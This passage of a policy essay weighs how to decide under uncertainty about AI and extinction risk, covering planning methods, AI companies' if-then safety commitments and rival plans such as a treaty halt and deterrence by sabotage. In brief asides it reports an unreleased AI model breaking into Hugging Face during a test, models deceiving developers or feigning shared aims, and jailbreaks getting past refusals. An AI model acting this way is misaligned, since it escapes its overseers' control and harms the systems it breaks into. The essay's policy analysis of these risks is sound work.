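The best health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the corrections can turn an outstanding programme into a poor one. But these figures include only the benefit of preventing extinction, and the main reason for buying an antiviral is to prevent pandemics that kill millions. A tenth of a century for all of humanity is also a very large benefit. Thorstad's models are evidence against the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, but it may still be worth doing under them.

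Defenders of that claim reply that the risk may fall. Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have dangerous technology but haven't yet learned to control it. The next table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth, in centuries, if the risk stays at 20% for a while and then drops.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
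|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3 |

The benefit can be very large if the dangerous period is short and the world becomes extremely safe afterwards. Thorstad doubts this, since new technology created the danger and later technology will be more powerful. Hopes that humanity will become wiser lack detail. But Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, a serious omission because defenders often rely on that possibility.

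*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this point, and adds that advanced AI may be a danger humanity has to survive only once. It puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, though its author admits this is a subjective judgement. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even 1% would be enough. A 1% chance that the table's figure of 160 centuries is right adds 1.6 centuries to the expected benefit, sixteen times the 0.1 centuries that Thorstad's simple model gives.

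Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that describing a possibility does not entitle anyone to give it a 1% probability. One could also describe a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. The time of perils hypothesis also combines three claims: risk is high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will stay low for perhaps a million years. Chappell replies that the 1% only illustrated the point that a hypothesis can be "inconclusive" and still matter a great deal.

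Chappell's arithmetic is correct, but if the chance is one in a million instead of 1%, the same 160 centuries add only 0.00016 centuries in expectation. Thorstad is right that the 1% needs evidence, and the size of the stakes is not evidence for either probability.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a usable probability for human extinction from AI. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. For AI, there are no comparable past events and no theory that would allow such an estimate, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by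 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Forecasters' track records can't settle whose estimates of small probabilities are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first one score better. A guess also does little to explain a policy to the people it burdens, such as companies that can no longer release their AI models openly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments owe those people an explanation.

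The usual reply is that a government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to make a choice. If it rejects a $20 billion programme to avert a $1 trillion loss, it is acting as though the programme has less than a 2% chance of working, unless it has some other reason to refuse. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities for rare events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and so has an interest in that conclusion.

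The reply is right that governments can't avoid choosing, but that doesn't improve a bad estimate. Often, though, a government needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Suppose a plan would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss. The plan is worth $12 billion at the 0.12% risk that the sceptics gave in the adversarial collaboration on AI, and $2 trillion at the concerned group's 20%. Both groups should accept the plan if it costs $5 billion, but if it costs $20 billion, they need to work out whose estimate is closer to the truth.

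In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting ignorance separately from chance. Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen. You know of only one star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. A single probability, such as 1/3, doesn't show the gap between the two. An expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance might have strong evidence for and against it, or almost no evidence at all.

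Lohn's method still leaves a decision to make. If a star pays $60, a ticket is clearly worth buying for less than $10 and clearly not worth buying for more than $40. Between those prices, it might be worth paying to see another side of the die.

### Can precaution replace the probabilities?

The precautionary principle is supposed to guide people who lack good probabilities. In its loose form, it is the rule that people should take precautions against serious harm even if nobody has proved that the harm will happen. This supports funding the antiviral, but it also supports forbidding the work, because a virus might escape from the laboratories developing the drug. Sagan and Ostro used the same reasoning against asteroid defence, arguing that anyone prudent enough to fear an impact should also fear misuse of the defence.

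In 2006 Gardiner proposed a narrower version, adapting conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. People should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gaining more than the minimum this option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- all the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

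The last condition excludes the mugger's threat, though deciding what is realistic requires a rough judgement of probability. The other conditions prevent the principle from forbidding everything. For example, developing asteroid deflection could lead to misuse, but not developing it could leave people defenceless. Neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the principle doesn't apply.

Gardiner's version doesn't support the antiviral either. The worst outcome of the programme is a pandemic that the drug fails to stop, after the government has spent $20 billion. That is slightly worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing. His version is more useful when a precaution reliably rules out the disaster, as when physicists decide not to switch on a machine that might be dangerous.

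*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) discusses the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, which start from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity. Someone who accepts that assumption may favour a worldwide ban on building such systems, which would reliably prevent the disaster if it held. But people who expect powerful AI to cure diseases care a great deal about losing those cures, so Gardiner's second condition fails for them.

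## How can a policy be designed to survive the failure of its premises?

The antiviral would fail if an attacker designed a virus to resist it. The advisers could argue that this is unlikely, but they could also change the plan so that resistance would do less damage. Several methods help planners do this, and they are most useful when people can't agree on how likely a premise is to fail.

### Planning around assumptions

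At the end of the Cold War, the US Army could no longer plan for one most likely future. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces, developed Assumption-Based Planning to help. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. List the assumptions the plan makes about the future, including those nobody has written down.
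2. Pick those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The denial test finds the load-bearing ones. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.
3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
4. Take shaping actions to keep the assumption true (or to make it false, if the planners would prefer that).
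5. Take hedging actions to prepare for the assumption failing anyway.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the last three steps with a dinner date. If the plan is to eat on the patio, a forecast of rain is a signpost. If the car is unreliable, repairing it is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

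Dewar and colleagues applied the method to the Army's draft doctrine for future wars, looking 25 to 30 years ahead. They found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. To learn which were vulnerable, they asked experts at RAND, including serving Army officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to explain what the Army was for. Before answering, each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed which changes the experts thought plausible, without asking them for predictions. The planners matched these changes with the assumptions and carried four forward.

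One of the four assumptions was that American long-range weapons would be effective. Its signposts were fairly clear, because other countries would have to demonstrate defences against precision weapons and stealth before fielding those defences. The main shaping action was to spend enough on research to defeat them. Another assumption was that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. The planners found no single event that would show whether this assumption had failed, since the United Nations could take over one or several peacekeeping missions without replacing the United States. They then imagined a world in which the United Nations had replaced it, and redesigned the Army around a combat force of only three to five divisions, with many more people assigned to training and domestic assistance.

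A redesign like that responds to an assumption that has already failed, and a hedge is whatever must be done today to keep that response possible. Dewar and colleagues give a clearer example. The oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the North Atlantic on the assumption that gas would stay expensive. Its planners imagined a reformed Soviet Union selling Europe much more gas, so Shell hedged by cutting the platform's cost and by not buying oil fields at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. The story comes from a book on strategic planning, and its author had good reason to choose a success.

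No organisation can take every action its planners think of. To decide which actions can't wait, Dewar and colleagues ask whether a signpost would give enough warning for each action to work. If there would be no warning, and the action wouldn't work after the assumption had failed, the organisation should consider acting now.

The next table applies the steps to three premises of the antiviral plan.

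| Premise | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Viruses in the family quickly become resistant in laboratory tests | Develop two drugs that attack the virus in different ways | Clean indoor air, which also removes resistant viruses |
| Timing | Developers are a year late in starting trials on patients | Pay a second team | Stockpile masks |
| Reach | In a drill, fewer than 30% of patients get the drug in time | Let pharmacies hand it out | Decide now who gets it first |

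An outbreak might give only weeks of warning, and a drug factory takes years to build, so the government can't wait for an outbreak before building the factory. The premises about the threat need different treatment from the others, because the government would welcome finding out that they were false. To reduce the risk of wasting its money if no outbreak comes, it can choose a drug that would also treat dengue.

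There is little evidence that the method prevents failures. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that watching a single plan can't prove a planning method works, and instead cite planners who have found theirs useful. Dewar's book describes a manufacturer that assumed in its planning that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed in late 2000 that the company should consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done so.

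### Running a plan through many futures

Several premises can also fail together, and planners can't imagine every combination. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers developed, uses a computer to examine hundreds or thousands of combinations:

1. Write down the plan, what it should achieve, and the quantities nobody can predict.
2. Simulate the plan in many futures, each with different values for those quantities.
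3. Search for the conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Revise the plan to cope with those conditions, and simulate it again.
5. Compare the plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done.

Lempert and Groves (2010), in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American west*, applied this approach to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in southern California. They found that the agency's existing plan would become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin. Letting the agency update the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. A revised plan eliminated more than 80%. It expanded groundwater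 storage and water recycling early, and added efficiency measures and storm-water capture only if the agency foresaw shortages.

These percentages are shares of simulated futures, so they don't mean the agency's chance of high costs fell by 80%. Letting the agency change course achieved most of the improvement, which is the more useful result.

An invented example shows how regret works. Suppose an engineered pandemic would cost $1,000 billion. An antiviral programme costs $20 billion and cuts the damage by 70%, unless the virus resists the drug. Cleaner indoor air costs $40 billion and cuts the damage from any virus by 40%. The table gives the total cost in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

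| Plan | No pandemic | Pandemic, drug works | Pandemic, virus resists | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 1,000 (760) | 1,000 (360) | 760 |
| Antiviral | 20 (20) | 320 (80) | 1,020 (380) | 380 |
| Cleaner air | 40 (40) | 640 (400) | 640 (0) | 400 |
| Both | 60 (60) | 240 (0) | 660 (20) | 60 |

The antiviral alone does badly if the virus is resistant. Adding cleaner air fixes that weakness, and the combined plan is never more than $60 billion worse than the best choice.

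The answer depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. If they leave out the resistant virus, the antiviral's largest regret falls to $80 billion, and it looks almost as good as the combined plan. Adding a new option can also change how the old ones rank, because regret compares each plan with the best one available.

Comparing plans by their largest regret also leaves out how likely each future is. If the chance of a pandemic were only 5%, with the two kinds of virus equally likely, doing nothing would cost $50 billion on average and the combined plan about $80 billion. The combined plan would still rank first by largest regret. People who can't agree on exact probabilities may agree on whether a future is too unlikely to determine the choice.

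Running more simulations can't correct an error in the underlying model. If the model wrongly assumes that people always take the drug when they get it, all 10,000 simulated futures will share that error. Building a good model also takes money and specialists. A $20 billion programme can afford this, but a small town choosing a flood wall may do better to spend an afternoon discussing the table above.

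### When to test a premise before paying for the plan

The water agency benefited from leaving some decisions for later. The extra value of being able to choose later, when you know more, is called option value. It is greatest when a decision is hard to reverse and useful evidence is coming.

Suppose the government can pay $200 million for a trial that shows whether the antiviral works in patients before deciding whether to fund the full $20 billion programme. The advisers still think there is a 50% chance that the drug works and a 6.3% chance that all five premises are true. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, the full programme has an expected benefit of $63 billion, or $43 billion after its cost.

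If the government runs the trial first, it builds the programme only if the drug works, so the expected cost falls from $20 billion to $10 billion. The expected benefit is still $63 billion, because a drug that doesn't work would have prevented nothing. The trial therefore adds $10 billion, minus its own cost. This is its value of information, which is how much knowing the result improves the decision.

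| Expected net benefit, in billions | $1 trillion loss | $250 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full programme now | +43.0 | −4.3 |
| Perfect trial first | +52.8 | +5.6 |
| Imperfect trial first | +45.5 | +3.0 |

The imperfect trial rejects 10% of drugs that work and approves 20% of those that don't. It is still worth having at either size of loss, though less so than a perfect trial. With the smaller loss, a minister should reject the full programme as it stands but pay for the trial. Advocates and critics who argue only about the $20 billion can easily overlook that option.

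So far the trial has caused no delay. If waiting for the result means that the programme would miss some pandemics, the government loses part of the $63 billion. With the larger loss and a perfect trial, testing first stops being better once the delay costs more than $9.8 billion, or about 16% of the benefit. In general, a perfect test should come first if:

(chance the premise is false) × (cost the test could save) > price of the test + cost of the delay

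This assumes that the government would otherwise go ahead without testing.

Making the programme easier to reverse reduces the reason to wait. Suppose the government can start building during the trial and, if the drug fails, recover three-quarters of the $20 billion by selling the factories. The expected net benefit is then $50.3 billion, only $2.5 billion less than if the government tested first and this caused no delay. If delay would cost more than $2.5 billion, the government should start building now and run the trial at the same time.

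Waiting can also be irreversible, since nobody can recover the years before an outbreak. And some premises are hard to test. Researchers can test whether a drug works in a trial, but not whether somebody is going to release a virus.

### Promising now to act later

Governments face this problem with advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early, on limited evidence, may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance could leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to control.

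An if-then commitment is one way to ease the dilemma. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) defines it as a promise that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that developers will delay the model if they aren't. Unlike Nordmann's "if-and-then", it keeps the condition explicit. People who disagree about whether a capability is coming can still agree on what to do if it comes. Those who doubt it will ever arrive can accept this because they expect the commitment to require little more than testing, while those who expect it soon also expect the safeguards soon.

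Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, or "tripwire", is an AI model whose advice could give someone without special expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person might have $50,000 and six months. The developer of such a model may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A developer who can't meet these conditions shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

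Nobody can test the trigger directly, because that would mean having volunteers make weapons. Researchers can instead ask people to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or quiz the model on biology. The quiz is easy to run, and a model that does badly on it could hardly replace an expert. But a good score is much weaker evidence of danger, because the model might still be useless in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers leave a buffer and add safeguards when a model gets close to the trigger.

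Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to be a first step towards regulation, and didn't think they would stop companies from racing for large profits. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the AI companies did

By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind. As Karnofsky describes them, OpenAI said it would stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Google DeepMind also discussed pausing, but had not yet said which capabilities would require which safeguards.

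Anthropic carried out part of its promise in May 2025, when it switched on stricter protections, mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reports that these protections proved affordable and that staff built better filters for dangerous requests because of the policy. It also reports that the policy's thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A lengthy laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

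In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, it would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. Anthropic added that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for later models alone. It now publishes goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it met one of these goals almost three months early, with an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters.

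thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. Anthropic has a reasonable case that pausing alone achieves little if rivals carry on, and Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause for that situation. But rivals and governments can't rely on a promise if the company that made it may rewrite it before having to make a major sacrifice.

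OpenAI's policy faced a harder test on 7 August 2026, when the company announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the release to strengthen safeguards, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. In November, OpenAI released another Critical model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

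OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold, as a good if-then commitment requires. But the company decided for itself that its safeguards were sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. Protection therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring.

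The trigger wasn't the only reason OpenAI slowed down. It also paused some training for two weeks after a test in which another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That pause came after a failure had already happened, whereas if-then commitments are supposed to prevent such failures.

### Triggers that come too late or go unmeasured

A reader of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* asks whether such commitments amount to racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The danger is real if safeguards take longer to build than the time left after the trigger. Suppose it takes a year to secure a model's weights, and models go from clearly harmless to dangerous in six months. A company that starts work at the first warning will be six months late. By Dewar and colleagues' test, it should start before any warning. Pausing can make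 up the six months, but only if the company does pause and nobody else builds the same model meanwhile.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that some triggers have already been met. It imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. AI models have since done such things, or nearly done them, so the essay concludes that companies should pause. A list written afterwards proves little, since its author can choose events that have already happened. But people do find reasons to raise a threshold once they reach it, and publishing both the threshold and the test in advance makes such a change easier to notice.

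A trigger is also useless if nobody measures whether it has been met. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This is a serious flaw in any policy that monitors only models already considered dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The company now requires monitoring for all such runs above a certain capability level, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs themselves. That covers many more models, but someone still has to judge correctly which ones are above the level.

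Shared triggers would answer the complaint that careful companies fall behind their competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes common safety standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed an agreed threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that this score is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

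Laws could provide some of the enforcement. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced AI to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Outsiders can then compare what a company promised with what it did, but publication doesn't ensure that the promise was good. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California applies its law to influence AI policy elsewhere.

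Anthropic's experience also shows that a commitment with a trigger can still face the evidence dilemma, when tests can't show whether a model has reached the trigger. The commitment should therefore specify what happens if the result is unclear. If the safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage from a dangerous model, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%, so an inconclusive test should usually trigger them.

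## What do rival plans for reducing AI risk each have to assume?

People who agree that advanced AI could be disastrous ask governments to do incompatible things. Some want an international halt to its development, some want rival powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and some want democracies to stay ahead of China. Others expect AI to change the world slowly and would rather make society better at withstanding harm. Supporters can state each plan as a valid argument, so the disagreement is about premises, and a government that does nothing new relies on premises too.

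### Halting by agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor any training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover training that companies already do.

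Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one.

The case for this treaty has several premises of each kind:

- **Threat:** companies may soon build a superintelligence, they are not on course to align it first, and a misaligned one could permanently disempower humanity.
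- **Plan:** leaders in Washington and Beijing come to believe this. Inspectors can find nearly all the chips, and dangerous training continues to need many of them. Governments can stop the relevant research and restrain countries that refuse to sign. Researchers use the extra time well.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to halt. But leaders of other countries may need to believe the risk is much higher before they hold back. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, argues that leaders who understood the danger wouldn't cheat, because building a superintelligence would be suicide. It accepts that a reckless state might try to build one if it believed it had a 95% chance of gaining great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

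Suppose a leader thinks that everyone dying would be D times as bad as winning the AI race would be good. Racing looks worthwhile to that leader if D is below 19 when the risk of everyone dying is 5%, below 9 when it is 10%, and below 1 when it is 50%. Most people would put D far above 19, but a treaty has to restrain the most reckless leader who has enough chips to race. The less certain the danger seems, the more the treaty depends on inspectors catching cheats.

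Inspectors would have one big advantage because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. But that advantage is shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three a year. At that rate, in just over four years an unmonitored training run could produce a model as capable as one the treaty bans today. The draft therefore also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". They also admit that the treaty would fail if somebody found a completely different way to build AI that needed few chips.

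Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That point may already have passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. If the point has passed, the treaty that Scher and colleagues thought technically sufficient in 2025 may now need the more invasive controls they had hoped to avoid.

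Critics of a pause have long asked what researchers would do with the time, since they learn about alignment largely by studying new models. Amodei agreed in 2023, when models couldn't yet deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This strengthens the case for a halt, because researchers could keep studying existing models under the treaty, though Amodei himself wants only to slow progress.

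The most serious objection to a halt is that it restrains only the countries that obey it, so a secret project elsewhere could reach superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen but reply that racing would be even more dangerous. Their reply is persuasive if nobody can align a superintelligence. Someone who thinks a careful developer might manage it has more reason to fear that a halt would let a careless one build superintelligence first.

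The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would start the halt in the United States alone. According to a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before a Chinese company caught up, so the Act needs the Chinese government's cooperation as much as the treaty does.

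Sanders accepts this and points to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). According to the same article, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an AI arms-control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

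The Act also assumes regulators can tell what counts as a superintelligence. The summary's definition includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The summary's definition might cover products already on sale, but the sponsors' probably wouldn't.

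### A recommendation nobody expects to follow

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that an international ban on large training runs would need force behind it. If a country outside the agreement built a data centre that might kill everyone on Earth, he wrote, the countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes, including against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, and not the first use of nuclear weapons.

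Yudkowsky didn't expect any government to adopt the proposal. His recommendation was conditional on the premise that anyone who builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions will kill everybody, and it described what preventing that would take.

Such a statement can reveal an unstated premise. Anyone who advocates a worldwide ban has to assume some consequence for a country that ignores it. Scher and colleagues write only that governments could go beyond sanctions to "other means at their disposal". A reader who finds airstrikes unacceptable has to doubt the danger, doubt that a ban needs force, or give up the ban. If governments did adopt the proposal, announcing in advance that they would use force would also make war by miscalculation less likely, which is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for being explicit.

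A government that is unsure of the premises can't decide what to do from the conditional alone. Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people, so it would kill 100 million people on average. If the strike would certainly prevent the data centre from killing all eight billion people, it saves more lives on average than it takes when the chance of that disaster is above 1.25%. If it has only a 10% chance of preventing the disaster, because somebody else would probably build the same system later, the threshold rises to 12.5%. A government would need to estimate how likely the disaster is and how likely the ban is to hold, and Yudkowsky's article assumes an answer to the first question.

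The historical precedents also offer limited reassurance, because neither involved a target with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor, and the book's website cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025. Both show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but the proposal is most alarming when the target is a nuclear-armed state.

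### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project rather than wait for the rival to use it. If both sides expect this, neither has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

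The threat premise is easier to accept here than in the case for a halt. A rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival kept control of it, so leaders can agree that it is dangerous even if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

The plan's premises are more doubtful. The plan assumes that each side can notice a dangerous project in time and disable it, that both sides know roughly what would provoke an attack, and that a side whose project is sabotaged won't respond with war.

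Detection is hard because a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes this point about agreements to limit AI progress, but the point applies to deterrence too. Spies can learn more than satellites can, but they make mistakes. Suppose 5% of large AI projects are really bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a state that acted on every flag would sabotage about two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

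Red lines are also hard to define for AI, because it improves in many small steps and no obvious step turns a commercial model into a bid for dominance. A nuclear test, by contrast, is a single event that instruments can record. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The Straits Times quotes an investor asking whether the agreement even defines an "incident". Agreeing on what would justify sabotage would be much harder.

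*The Straits Times* also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what might happen if out-of-control AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States. It is unclear how either government would show the other that the break-in wasn't deliberate. MAIM would increase this danger because each side would already expect sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but warns that it risks military escalation and would probably slow progress without stopping it for good. It adds that if companies made their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state could stop them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

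Supporters can reply that fear of sabotage would slow both countries, whereas a race speeds both up. Hendrycks and colleagues also offer MAIM partly as a prediction of what states will do. If they are right, refusing to plan for sabotage won't prevent it, and governments would be safer discussing the rules beforehand. That is a good argument for talks, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would work.

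### Keeping democracies ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that democracies therefore needed a comfortable lead, part of which they could use to make AI safe. Amodei makes a related case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies should share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries, and make joining the coalition increasingly attractive to everyone else.

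Their argument assumes that:

- powerful AI will arrive within a few years and largely determine military power;
- an authoritarian state that led in AI would threaten people beyond its borders;
- chips are the main bottleneck, and export controls can keep them from China;
- the leaders would use their advantage to work carefully, and careful work would be enough;
- the democracies wouldn't use the same technology to oppress their own citizens.

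The evidence about chips is mixed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet it estimated that American models were only "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic attributes the narrow lead to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, access to foreign data centres and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It thinks that closing these gaps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends.

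Critics of the second premise point out that repression at home doesn't make a country a threat to others. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. Anthropic replies that China already hacks foreign governments and companies and exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. These actions do harm people abroad, but they are far from enough to show that China would use superintelligence to dominate the world.

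In September 2026 Amodei added a proposal to slow down. Companies would give independent evaluators access like that of employees, democracies would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to include authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists the slowdown must not let China overtake.

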